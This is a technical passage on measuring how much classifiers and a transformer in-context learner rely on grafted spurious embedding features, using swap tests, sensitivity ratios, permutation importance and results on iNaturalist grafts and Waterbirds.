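The nearest-centroid illustration allows a rough comparison of the ways to strengthen a graft. Multiplying the block's values by B in every example changes its signal share from q to B²q/(1 − q + B²q). At a 10% minority ratio, the average minority margin reaches zero under any of these conditions:

| Change to the graft | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Add random dimensions | About 427 of the 768 |
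| Choose the dimensions with the largest class differences | About 115, if the differences follow a bell curve |
| Enlarge the values of an average random block | About 2.9 times |

Changing the number of swapped dimensions has the weakest effect. A random block of 427 dimensions is more than twice as large as any in the experiments, and it would make over half of the embedding unreliable. Selecting specific dimensions instead of a random block has a similar effect with far fewer of them, but it also removes the best evidence for the correct label. In either case, the remaining dimensions hold only 44% of the original signal. The experimenter should check that a classifier trained only on the remaining dimensions can still do the task, since otherwise a low score could mean that too little core evidence remains.

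Scaling the grafted block preserves the evidence outside it and lets experimenters vary availability while keeping the minority ratio and the dimensions fixed. Harutyunyan's group varied the strength of a vector added to Waterbirds embeddings, but not the scale of the grafts. An enlarged block is less realistic, because the encoder would not normally produce such values, and its effect depends on the method. It would strongly affect 1-NN, which compares distances, but not linear regression without a penalty. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread before training would cancel the enlargement completely.

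## Measuring reliance on the grafted features

After a classifier answers the balanced queries, the experimenter must determine whether its errors come from relying on the block. Harutyunyan and colleagues score each method by its accuracy on minority queries. This accuracy falls if a classifier relies on the block, but it also falls somewhat if the classifier ignores the block, so the score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

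### Minority-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy requires groups that stay the same throughout the test set. In Waterbirds, group 1 is always landbirds on water, but in the grafted tests it could be frogs with a squirrel's block in one task and foxes with a newt's block in the next. Each task also has only one query. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore identify the rarest groups among each task's labelled examples and count the answer as a minority prediction if the query belongs to one of them. Minority-group accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct, pooled over all tasks. Majority-group accuracy is the same measure for the most common groups.

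About 4,096 of the 8,192 test queries are minority queries. At a true accuracy of 98%, the sampling error would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the pooled accuracy estimate is precise even though each task contributes only one answer.

Pooling the two minority groups loses little information in this design. The program draws the two species in random order, so groups 1 and 2 have the same expected accuracy, and the lower of the two accuracies would differ from their average only by chance. In an asymmetric design such as CelebA, the definition includes only the rarest group, blond men.

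Pooling hides how the errors are spread over tasks. An accuracy of 95% could mean that a classifier gets one minority query in twenty wrong in every task, or that it gets every minority query wrong in one task out of twenty and none wrong in the others. With one query per task, the two cases look the same. An experimenter could tell them apart by using fewer tasks with several hundred queries each.

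### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A graft replaces values that pointed to a minority example's correct class with values that point to the other class. Losing the original values and gaining the new ones can both cause errors, but only errors caused by the new values involve reliance on the block.

The nearest-centroid illustration separates these effects. Its average margin is 1 without grafts and 1 − 2(1 − m)q for minority examples, where m is the minority ratio and q the block's signal share. A classifier that ignored the block would use only the other dimensions, so its average margin would be 1 − q on every example, grafted or not. The loss of margin on minority examples is therefore the sum of two parts:

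2(1 − m)q = q + (1 − 2m)q.

Missing evidence accounts for q of the lost margin, and reliance on the grafted features accounts for (1 − 2m)q. For an average block (q = 0.13) and m = 0.1, these are 0.13 and 0.104, so more than half of the loss would occur without any reliance.

Accuracy divides differently. The following table uses the same noise as the earlier illustration, and m = 0.1:

| Signal share q | No grafts | Grafted, block ignored | Grafted, block used (minority examples) |
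|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 97.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| 0.26 | 97.7% | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| 0.50 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 58.7% |

In the first row, missing evidence lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and reliance lowers it by 2.7. The missing evidence accounts for over half of the lost margin but less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, because a classifier that doesn't use the block is also unaffected by the noise in it. In real embeddings, where many dimensions duplicate each other, the missing evidence probably matters even less. But when a method scores 97% or 98% on minority queries, a 0.8-point loss is large enough to change the interpretation.

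### Control conditions

Several comparisons can separate the two causes. These are the average margins of the nearest-centroid classifier at q = 0.13 and m = 0.1:

| Labelled examples | Queries | Average margin | Use of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrafted | Ungrafted | 1 | Difficulty of the task itself |
| 10% grafted | Majority | 0.974 | Half the gap to the minority margin is reliance |
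| 50% grafted | Majority or minority | 0.87 | Missing evidence, with a new classifier |
| 10% grafted | Block made uninformative | 0.87 | Missing evidence, with the same classifier |
| 10% grafted | Minority | 0.766 | Both causes together |
| Ungrafted | Minority | 0.74 | Effect of training without counterexamples |

The comparison with majority queries takes the least compute because it needs no further training. The dimensions outside the block contribute 1 − q to both margins, so they cancel in the gap, which is 2(1 − 2m)q, or twice the reliance. Harutyunyan and colleagues judge reliance by this comparison. The gap, like minority accuracy, can be small in easy tasks.

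The accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced grafts shows how well a classifier can do using the remaining dimensions. If the original classifier does worse on minority queries, the difference is the accuracy it loses by relying on the grafted features. In the balanced Waterbirds control mentioned earlier, Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested an in-context learner that had largely memorised the task. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with balanced examples and 84.8% with the usual 10% ratio, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

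Balanced training produces a second classifier, which may differ from the first in other ways. An experimenter can instead keep the original classifier and replace the block in each query with values that carry no information about the class. For the nearest-centroid classifier, the midpoint between the two class averages is exactly neutral. Neutral values are harder to find for other classifiers.

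Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, studied this problem for components inside a neural network. They divide the harm from replacing a component's value into "deletion", which removes information the model needs, and "spoofing", which inserts information that makes the model treat the input as a different one or that conflicts with the rest of the input in a way that did not occur in training. These correspond closely to missing and misleading evidence. To measure deletion alone, they searched for the constant value that raises the model's error least, and they proved that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average.

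They then compared this constant with the usual choices in GPT-2, using sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the component's average value, and 18% as much as a value from another random input. Most of the damage from the usual replacements was therefore spoofing. A block of zeros or averages could mislead a classifier in the same way, leading the experimenter to overestimate the missing evidence and underestimate reliance. Searching for the least harmful constant avoids much of this. For 1-NN, leaving the block out of the distance calculation is simpler, because any constant block lies closer to some labelled examples than to others.

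Training and testing without grafts shows how hard the two species are to tell apart. Training without grafts and testing on grafted queries shows how a classifier behaves when it has had no chance to learn that the block is unreliable. In the illustration, that classifier's minority margin is 0.74, only 0.026 below the margin of the one trained with 10% counterexamples. The nearest-centroid classifier hardly learns from the counterexamples, and it relies on the block mostly because the block was good evidence before grafting. A method that learned more from the counterexamples would show a wider gap between the two margins.

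### Swapping the block of one test example

Comparisons between groups involve different queries, some of which are harder than others. A direct swap test avoids this problem by using the same query twice. The experimenter records the prediction for the query, replaces only its block with the block of a donor from the other class, and records the new prediction. Any change in the prediction must come from the block.

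For a linear classifier with weights w, grafting changes the score by the sum of w(j)(d(j) − x(j)) over the dimensions j in the block, where x is the query and d is the donor. The other dimensions cancel. In the nearest-centroid illustration, the average change equals the gap between majority and minority margins. A swap test measures this gap as precisely as a direct comparison of the margins, with only about a tenth as many queries.

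The experimenter can count how often the predicted class flips or record the change in the score. Flips relate directly to accuracy, but the change in score also shows when a classifier relies heavily on the grafted block without its prediction flipping, as may happen in easy tasks.

A swap also combines two photographs in one embedding, which could disturb a classifier regardless of class. To check for this, the experimenter can repeat the test with a donor from the query's own class. This swap still mixes two photographs, but the swapped block indicates the query's class. Subtracting its effect from that of the original swap leaves the part due to the class information.

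In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use swaps to test language models trained on preferences, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term for each hotel determine which is better. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, only correlate with being the better hotel in the training data. Moya and colleagues copy a hotel's profile, replace these seven fields with those of another hotel, and compare the model's scores for the two versions. A model that ignored the seven fields would score both equally. Their measure of reliance, the "counterfactual energy", is the average squared difference between the scores.

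Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling out. But doubling all of a model's scores quadruples the energy, even if its decisions stay the same, so the measure works best for comparing models with similar score ranges.

### The causal sensitivity ratio

The column swaps of Vlontzos and colleagues, described earlier, give a result that doesn't depend on scale because it is a ratio of two changes. The artificial hospital data have ten columns: three for the patient's health (C), three for distortions from the equipment (S, multiplied by a strength α) and four of noise. A hidden factor, such as the patients' social background, affects both the distortions and the outcome, but the distortions themselves have no effect on the outcome. The distortions also vary from hospital to hospital.

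Vlontzos and colleagues divide the average absolute change from swapping S by the average absolute change from swapping C, taking the replacement values from another hospital. They call the result the causal sensitivity ratio. A ratio near 0 means the model barely responds to the distortions, and a ratio above 1 means it responds more strongly to them than to the patient's health.

For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, Vlontzos and colleagues derive the ratio exactly. They assume one column for each signal, both with a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with each other. Let ρ_C and ρ_S be the covariances of C and S with the outcome. Because the signals are uncorrelated, the regression finds each weight separately:

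w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ) and w_S = αρ_S / (α² + λ).

Swapping S changes the prediction by w_S times α times the change in S, and swapping C changes it by w_C times the change in C. Dividing the averages gives

ratio = [α² / (α² + λ)] × (ρ_S / ρ_C) × (1 + λ)κ,

where κ corrects for the shift between hospitals. It is 1 if there is no shift and 1.516 in the experiments.

With ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, the formula gives 3.54, and the measured ratio was 3.56. Across all combinations of ρ_S and ρ_C at α = 1, the measured ratio had a correlation of 0.997 with ρ_S/ρ_C. The formula is much less accurate at other values of α. Because λ was only 0.001, the formula still gives about 3.5 at α = 0.5 and α = 2, but the measured ratios were 2.15 and 6.51. The experiments therefore support the formula's predictions about the effect of the correlations, but not about the effect of the distortion's strength.

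The formula also implies that the ratio is above zero whenever S is correlated with the outcome, for any penalty and any number of examples. Vlontzos and colleagues call this unavoidable "spurious routing". Within one hospital, however, using S is sensible, because the hidden factor affects the outcome and only S gives information about it. The best classifier for the labelled examples can therefore have a high ratio, which is why Hermann and colleagues measured bias relative to an optimal classifier.

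For a graft, the ratio would compare the effect of swapping the block with the effect of swapping everything else. Ignoring noise, the nearest-centroid classifier would have a ratio of (1 − 2m)q/(1 − q), which is 0.12 for an average block. This is low mostly because the block is small. A classifier trained on ungrafted data, whose training did nothing to reduce its reliance on the block, would have a ratio of only 0.15. The experimenter needs this baseline to interpret the 0.12, which could otherwise suggest that the classifier barely uses the block.

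The ratio is uninformative if both signals share a single column, as an earlier section explained, but partial overlap is more likely in practice. Vlontzos and colleagues rotated the distortions towards the health signal by up to 40 degrees, giving an overlap of about 20%. The correlation between the ratio and ρ_S/ρ_C never fell below 0.90, but the average ratio rose from 1.74 to 3.21. When signals overlap, the ratio can still rank situations by reliance, but a threshold such as 1 is no longer meaningful. The same limitation applies to grafts if the experimenter interprets them as visible traits, since a trait such as fur colour can be partly in the block and partly outside it.

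### Results for an in-context learner

Vlontzos and colleagues also tested TabPFN, an in-context learner pretrained on artificial tables. Its ratio had a correlation of 0.979 with ρ_S/ρ_C, almost as high as that of ridge regression.

TabPFN is more flexible than ridge regression, but it had a higher ratio, meaning it was more vulnerable to the shortcut, in only 15 of 64 settings. Most of these had strong, highly predictive distortions. With ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, for example, its ratio was 5.78, compared with 3.56 for ridge regression.

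More labelled examples did not always help. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 512 raised TabPFN's ratio from 3.14 to 4.95 when the distortions were the stronger signal, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.60 when the health signal was stronger. Ridge regression showed the same pattern. More examples seem to make a learner rely more on whichever signal predicts better. Grafted tasks resemble the second case, since the rest of the embedding normally predicts the label better than an average block does. Improvement with more examples on grafts therefore does not guarantee improvement on a shortcut that predicts better than the core features.

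*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) reports results that need not conflict with these. It tested whether TabPFN can ignore useless columns, which is a different ability from not relying on a column that predicts well in the labelled examples and fails afterwards. Hu and Ghelichi gave TabPFN tables with two informative columns and added random ones until there were 512 columns in total, and its performance stayed high. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the extra columns were nonlinear transformations of the informative two. Neither kind of extra column was misleading, because the random ones had no systematic connection with the outcome and the transformed ones had the same connection in the test data as in the labelled rows.

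### Swapping as a remedy

Grafting can also reduce a classifier's reliance on the grafted features. Vlontzos and colleagues describe a method they call S-swap augmentation, which copies each labelled row, keeping the outcome but replacing the distortion columns with those of a row from another hospital. The copies weaken the link between distortions and outcome, and the learner's weights don't have to change.

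At ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, the augmentation had these effects, where the error is the typical size of prediction errors in new hospitals:

| Learner | Ratio before | Ratio after | Reduction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.560 | 0.926 | 74.0% | 5.146 | 3.387 |
| TabPFN | 5.777 | 0.067 | 98.8% | 3.486 | 3.539 |

TabPFN's average response to a swap of the distortions fell from 1.891 to 0.053, while its response to a swap of the health columns rose from 0.144 to 1.347, so the ratio did not fall because the model had stopped responding to anything. Even so, its predictions in new hospitals became slightly worse. Drawing the labelled rows equally from all the hospitals reduced the ratio less, to 2.17, but lowered the error to 3.176.

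Predictions can also improve without a drop in reliance. When Vlontzos and colleagues added copies that contained only the health signal, the error of ridge regression fell by 26% but its ratio rose by 12%. An experimenter should therefore report both reliance and prediction error.

The most extreme example comes from Vlontzos and colleagues, who used real measurements of 16,382 human pancreas cells from five sequencing technologies. They estimated which directions in the data reflected the technology, then made the outcome, insulin gene activity, depend partly on one of them. Swapping reduced the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38, but the prediction error rose from 1.74 to 9.12. They attribute the rise to swapped cells that don't resemble the output of any real technology.

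In a grafted task, the equivalent would be to copy every labelled example and replace the copy's block with the block from a randomly chosen labelled example of either class. The copies would have a minority ratio of about 50%, which would raise the ratio in the combined set from 10% to about 30%. For the nearest-centroid classifier, this would halve the cost of reliance, from 0.104 to 0.052. The method would require knowing which dimensions form the block, information that ERM and 1-NN are not given.

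Swapped pairs are more useful for this purpose when the model scores their two members differently, because training has nothing to correct in a pair the model already scores equally. Moya and colleagues added swapped pairs, marked as equally good, to the training data. With 500 randomly chosen pairs, the hotel model was 74.6% accurate on test data in which the misleading correlations were reversed. With the 500 pairs whose scores had differed most before this training, it was 92.1% accurate.

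### Shuffling a feature across the test set

Swapping a feature among all test examples at once gives a single figure for a model. This is permutation importance, which statisticians developed for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a general version called model reliance:

model reliance = (expected error after switching the feature) / (expected error before).

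To calculate the numerator, they pair the feature's value from one example with the label and all other features of another, and average the error over all such pairs. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. They also consider the difference between the two errors instead of the ratio.

Test data matters greatly for grafts. At q = 0.13 and m = 0.1, the nearest-centroid classifier in the accuracy table has an error of 2.3% on majority examples and 5.8% on minority examples. On data with 10% minority examples, as in training, its overall error is about 2.7%. Shuffling the blocks makes half of them contradict the label, which raises the error to about 4.1% and gives a model reliance of about 1.5.

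On the balanced queries, half of the blocks already contradict the label. Shuffling replaces one random arrangement with another, so the error stays at about 4.1% and model reliance is 1, the same as for a classifier that ignores the block. Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models with squared error explains this result, because reliance above 1 requires the feature to be correlated with the label or the other features in the test data, and balancing removes both correlations. To use model reliance on grafts, experimenters should therefore calculate it on queries with the training ratio, not on the balanced queries used for minority-group accuracy.

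The difference in error rates is also safer than the ratio for grafted tasks, because when a classifier makes almost no errors, a few more can increase its error rate many times over. In the example, the difference is 1.4 percentage points, which is easier to compare between methods.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish model reliance from "algorithm reliance", the loss of accuracy after removing a feature and retraining. Retraining compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either relies on the feature. A classifier may depend heavily on a block even if a new one trained without it does equally well by using duplicate information elsewhere in the embedding. The same distinction separates the control that trains on balanced grafts from the one that makes the block uninformative.

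They also stress that equally accurate models can rely on a feature to very different degrees, so they calculate the highest and lowest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. Many classifiers can fit the labelled examples of a grafted task perfectly, some using the block and some not. A high reliance score therefore describes the classifier that a particular training method produced, and doesn't mean that fitting the data required using the block.

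### Inputs that could not exist

All swap tests face the objection that the altered input may be unlike anything real. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, explains that when features are related, shuffling one of them independently makes a model predict in regions where it had no training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the example of a shuffled table that contains retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A model's behaviour on such examples may be unrelated to its behaviour on real people.

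The clearest case from Borgonovo and colleagues is a regression on Boston house prices that includes products of pairs of features. Shuffling the zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72, and the variable that had been most important without restrictions became a minor one. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

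Their restricted method first converts each feature's values so that they follow a standard bell curve. It then predicts one feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the examples, adds them back to the predictions and reverses the conversion. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula (a standard model of dependence) describes how the features are related. They also tried knockoffs, artificial features designed to preserve the relations between the real ones, but the importance of the zoning variable was still 54.

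Restricting the swap changes the measure so that it counts only the information a feature adds to the others. In one of Borgonovo and colleagues' tests, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features. Raising the correlation between two of them from 0 to 0.9 reduced the restricted importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although the outcome depended on both exactly as before.

A restricted method, which gives each query a block that fits the rest of its embedding, would defeat the purpose of a graft because the test needs contradictory inputs. In data with a 10% minority ratio, a query would get a block from its own class about nine times in ten. The mix of matching and contradicting blocks would be the same after shuffling as before, so the error would hardly change even for a classifier that relied on the block.

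A better reply is that the training data covers grafted queries. A full task includes 40 labelled examples with the same kind of mismatch, whereas the Boston regression had no training examples with implausible combinations. This reply fails for tasks with 16 or fewer labelled examples, which contain no grafts.

The effect of implausible feature combinations also depends on the type of model. For ordinary linear regression, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove that shuffling a feature raises the total squared error by an average of 2β²Σ(x − x̄)², where β is the feature's weight and x̄ its average. This increase depends only on the weight and the spread of the feature, so implausible combinations add no further error. The guarantee doesn't cover the Boston regression, because it multiplied features together, and it doesn't cover transformers either.

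An experimenter can check the predictions for signs that the swap test is measuring a classifier's reaction to strange inputs more than its reliance on the block. One sign is that scores on grafted queries go far beyond the range of scores on ungrafted ones. Another is that blocks from the query's own class change the predictions nearly as much as blocks from the other class. Borgonovo and colleagues compared the spread of predictions before and after shuffling, and in a related analysis found that one artificial version of a house worth 8.8 on the dataset's scale had received a prediction of about −1,000.

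## Results on the grafted iNaturalist tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues used grafted tasks to train an in-context learner and to compare it with 1-NN, ERM and GroupDRO on species absent from its training data. With 400 labelled examples, all four methods classified more than 98% of minority queries correctly. On Waterbirds-severe, where a strong added vector marks the background, the same learner misclassified almost every query in its worst group.

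### Training the in-context learner

The learner is a transformer with six layers and 80 million weights. Training on four million tasks, in batches of 32, took 125,000 updates and about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained every version five times and reported the average.

In the paper's "naive" approach, the learner reads the labelled examples in sequence and predicts each label before seeing it. Since these examples have a 10% minority ratio, training rewards predictions based on the block. The balanced queries described earlier remove this reward, because predicting from the block gives the wrong label in half of them.

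The team also shuffled the 768 dimensions in each training task, using the same order for every embedding in that task. Dimension 301, for example, then has a different meaning in every task. The learner can't store in its weights which dimensions distinguish species, so it has to infer them from the labelled examples.

Some versions of the learner also receive a group label after each labelled example, which gives the example's class and the class its block comes from. GroupDRO uses the same information, but ERM and 1-NN don't.

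Finally, in some versions, each query had a one-in-four chance of being a copy of an earlier labelled example. The learner can answer such a query by finding the original and copying its label. Harutyunyan and colleagues added these repeats to encourage induction heads, circuits in a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current input and copy what came after it. With the repeats, training typically left its initial plateau after about 3,000 updates instead of 10,000. 1-NN would also copy the label of an identical example, so the repeats may push the learner towards comparing examples.

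### Accuracy on unseen classes

The best learner combined balanced queries, shuffled dimensions, group labels and repeated examples. The table gives minority-group accuracy on tasks made from the 48 held-out categories:

| Method | Group labels | 4 examples | 16 | 32 | 128 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 89.67% | 94.65% | 96.17% | 97.70% | 98.43% |
| 1-NN | No | 92.08% | 95.84% | 97.17% | 98.49% | 98.80% |
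| In-context learner | No | 92.15% | 94.67% | 96.86% | 98.46% | 98.61% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 91.20% | 95.33% | 97.39% | 98.46% | 99.01% |
| Best in-context learner | Yes | 92.28% | 94.93% | 97.73% | 98.99% | 99.06% |

With 400 examples, the best learner is 0.05 points ahead of GroupDRO. That is about two of the roughly 4,096 minority queries in a test, and less than the variation between runs. Its lead over ERM is 0.63 points, or about 26 queries, which is too large to explain by chance. It makes 40% fewer errors than ERM.

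Much of this lead depends on the group labels. Without them, the learner scores 98.61%, slightly below 1-NN, which requires no training. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe their best learner as matching or outperforming the conventional methods from 32 examples upwards. This is accurate, but that learner uses group labels, which ERM and 1-NN do not. Compared with methods that also use group labels, its clearest advantage is at 128 examples, where it beats GroupDRO by half a point.

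The effect of the group labels also shows that the grafts do some harm. With 16 examples, none of them grafted, the block always agrees with the class, so the group label adds nothing. The two versions of the learner then differ by 0.26 points. The difference grows to 0.87 points with 32 examples, when the first counterexamples appear, and is still 0.45 points with 400. Labeling the grafted examples therefore helps the learner avoid some errors, but there are few such errors.

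Harutyunyan and colleagues compared majority-group and minority-group accuracy for learners trained with balanced queries and shuffled dimensions, and found almost no sign of reliance on the spurious features. But the task is so easy that the learners could have made some use of those features and still produced this result, as the nearest-centroid illustration showed.

### What four examples reveal about the graft

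The smallest tasks best indicate how strong the shortcut is, because none of their four labelled examples is grafted, so the examples provide no evidence that the block will mislead. 1-NN still classifies 92.08% of minority queries correctly on these tasks.

Since no method can exceed 100%, all sources of error together lower 1-NN's accuracy by at most 7.9 points. These include the shortage of examples and the ordinary difficulty of telling two species apart, as well as the graft, so the graft alone must account for less than that.

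On Waterbirds-severe, where the shortcut is strong, 1-NN scores only 5.44% with four examples. Some of the gap between 92% and 5% arises because landbirds and waterbirds are harder to separate than two random species when each class has only two examples. But 1-NN scores 65.29% on ordinary Waterbirds with the same photographs, encoder and number of examples, so the added vector alone lowers accuracy by about 60 points.

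A short calculation shows why 1-NN withstands the graft. Suppose that two embeddings of the same class have an average squared distance of D₁, and two embeddings of different classes have a larger one, D₂, with both spread evenly over the dimensions. If a fraction f of a query's dimensions comes from the other class, its expected squared distances are

to its own class: (1 − f)D₁ + fD₂

to the other class: (1 − f)D₂ + fD₁.

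The wrong class is farther away by (1 − 2f)(D₂ − D₁), where f is the fraction of the embedding that the block covers. An average block covers 13%, which leaves 74% of the original difference, and the largest block in the experiments covers 26%, which leaves 48%. A random block would have to cover half of the embedding before the wrong class became nearer on average.

The vector in Waterbirds-severe has no such limit. If its length is r times the average embedding length, it adds 4r² times the square of that average to the squared distance between birds on different backgrounds. An earlier section showed that, at full strength, this makes a bird's nearest neighbour almost always one on the same background.

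The random graft is therefore a weak shortcut. Even a method that weights all 768 dimensions equally and has seen no counterexample usually gets the right answer. A method can score high on grafted tasks without being able to detect and ignore an unreliable feature.

### Naive and balanced training compared

A useful test should separate training methods that encourage shortcuts from those that discourage them. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained learners with both the naive approach and balanced queries, so their results show how well the grafted tasks do this. With shuffled dimensions in both cases, and no group labels or repeated examples, the scores were:

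| Training and test data | Labelled examples | Naive training | Balanced queries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafted tasks | 400 | 98.18% | 98.55% | 0.37 points |
| Waterbirds-severe | 512 | 77.49% | 90.20% | 12.71 points |

Each learner was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, so these figures don't measure transfer to a new shortcut. But the grafted tasks used new classes, while Waterbirds-severe used new photographs of the same two classes. The scores also use different measures, minority-group accuracy in one case and worst-group accuracy in the other, though this can hardly explain a difference 34 times as large.

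On the grafted tasks, naive training gives the learner only a weak incentive to use the block, because the remaining dimensions already classify nearly every example correctly. On Waterbirds-severe, the background is easier to extract than the type of bird. With few examples, the background can easily be the better predictor of the label, and naive training rewards the learner for using it.

The learning curves on Waterbirds-severe make the contrast clearer. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and both in-context learners trained on Waterbirds-severe with shuffled dimensions:

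| Method | 4 examples | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 5.44% | 27.92% | 52.58% | 71.20% |
| ERM | 6.81% | 35.30% | 45.84% | 75.69% |
| GroupDRO | 7.42% | 17.62% | 65.13% | 86.89% |
| Learner, naive training | 10.89% | 58.40% | 74.28% | 77.49% |
| Learner, balanced queries | 61.94% | 81.93% | 88.36% | 90.20% |

With 512 examples, 1-NN, ERM and GroupDRO are spread over almost 16 points, compared with 0.6 points on the grafted tasks with 400.

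The learner trained with balanced queries reaches 61.94% with only four examples, while the conventional methods stay below 8%. Four examples can hardly teach it that the background is unreliable, so it must have learned this during training. Shuffling changes the position of each number in the added vector but not the numbers themselves, so the learner may have learned to recognise the vector by its unusual size or pattern. Its lead over GroupDRO, which starts afresh with each set of examples, is therefore partly due to having been trained on this particular shortcut two million times.

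### A test close to its ceiling

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried three learning rates for each version of the learner and kept the one with the best average score on the test. The usual practice is to make this choice on separate data and use the test only once. They did have separate grafted tasks, made from new photographs of the 191 training categories, but the scores there were always around 99.5% to 100%, too close together to show which learning rate was best.

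Choosing settings and variants on the test data makes the reported scores slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy averages is partly high by chance. The conventional methods benefited too, because the team chose their settings separately for every number of labelled examples, with as many as 24 combinations for GroupDRO. The team chose the learner's settings only once, at the maximum length, but the learner's reported best version is also the best of ten variants. These effects could easily reverse a lead of 0.05 points, but they could not produce the gap of almost 13 points between naive and balanced training on Waterbirds-severe.

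When nearly all methods score between 98% and 99%, the test can show only about one point of improvement in robustness, and some of the remaining errors may come from photographs that are hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the graft. In a separate experiment, a learner trained only on Waterbirds classified ungrafted pairs of amphibian and mammal categories with 98.5% accuracy when it had 512 examples. The learner trained on grafts with balanced queries and shuffled dimensions scored 98.55% on grafted minority queries with 400 examples. The comparison is only approximate because the learners and categories differ, but it suggests that many of the remaining errors would occur without any grafts.

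Running the same methods on ungrafted versions of the test tasks would settle this and take little extra work, but Harutyunyan and colleagues report no such control.

### From grafts to Waterbirds

The team trained on many artificial tasks to get a learner that could handle new shortcuts. An earlier learner, trained on the single task of ordinary Waterbirds with balanced queries and shuffled dimensions, could not. It did well on new tasks with no planted shortcut, reaching 99.7% accuracy with 100 examples on pairs of bird species. On Waterbirds-severe, however, it classified every majority query correctly and every minority query incorrectly.

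Harutyunyan and colleagues asked the same learner to classify the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which made the type of bird the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. Even when background and bird were unrelated in the labelled examples, it identified the background only 58.5% of the time. The learner had apparently learned to ignore this one background feature, even when the background was the correct answer. The team concluded that it had not learned to find unreliable features from examples.

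The block differed in almost every task used to train the learner on grafts, so the learner could not succeed by ignoring one fixed feature. The next table compares it with the other methods at 256 labelled examples. The team did not test it with 512 because the learner was trained on sequences of at most 400, and transformers of this type perform poorly on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

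| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 91.96% | 61.74% |
| ERM | 88.10% | 65.35% |
| GroupDRO | 89.79% | 78.57% |
| Best learner trained on grafts | 92.23% | 2.34% |
| Same type of learner, trained on the test's own dataset | 92.46% | 90.75% |

On Waterbirds, a learner trained on grafted plants and animals did about as well as one trained on Waterbirds itself, even though it had never seen the task. It beat ERM by four points and GroupDRO by more than two. But 1-NN did almost as well, because the background is only a weak cue in these embeddings, so this result is limited evidence that the learner can handle a strong shortcut.

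The 2.34% on Waterbirds-severe is far below the 50% that guessing would give. In its worst group, the learner almost always follows the background, even though its input includes about 12 counterexamples from each minority group and group labels that state the background of every labelled example. The other methods do far better with the same embeddings, and a learner of the same type reaches 90.75% after training on this dataset, so the information needed for the right answer is available and a transformer of this size can learn to use it.

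### Varying the strength of the added vector

Harutyunyan and colleagues then varied the length of the added vector from zero, which gives ordinary Waterbirds, to the average length of an embedding, which gives Waterbirds-severe. The learner trained on grafts did well until the vector reached about 40% of that average.

By the formula above, the squared distance that the vector puts between the two backgrounds grows with the square of the vector's length. It is 0.64 at 40% and 4 at full length, so the learner begins to fail when the squared distance is about a sixth of its final value. The learner also rescales every embedding at its input, a step the team added because it expected lengths to change on the Waterbirds data. As the vector grows, rescaling leaves less of the original bird's embedding in the learner's input. If the vector is at right angles to the original embedding, it accounts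 for r²/(1 + r²) of the squared length of the result, which is 14% at r = 0.4 and 50% at r = 1.

The sweep shows that the learner can tolerate an added vector of moderate size, but does not show that it detects and ignores the vector. A short vector may be too weak to change many predictions, as with the grafts. Running 1-NN and ERM over the same range would distinguish the two cases. If they also remained accurate up to 40%, the learner's performance over that range would need no special explanation.

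### Why the learner fails

Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the spurious feature in Waterbirds-severe is a much more severe challenge than the grafts. The distance calculation and the sweep both support this. But severity can't be the whole explanation, since GroupDRO reaches 78.57% on the same data. It doesn't explain why the learner's performance drops so much more than that of methods with no experience of shortcuts.

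The team also thinks that training on only one type of spurious feature probably affected what the learner can generalise to. A graft replaces at most 199 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, while the added vector changes all of them. A learner could do well on grafts by comparing many separate parts of the embedding and going with the majority, but this strategy would fail when a vector changes every part.

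The results for the learner trained on ordinary Waterbirds are some evidence against this account. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the background is spread over many dimensions in DINOv2 embeddings, so that learner had trained with a widely spread feature and still got every minority query wrong on Waterbirds-severe. But its training had involved only a single weak feature, so the result doesn't rule the account out. A better test would be to train on grafts whose blocks have enlarged values. If that learner handled Waterbirds-severe, the strength of the training shortcuts would matter more than their type.

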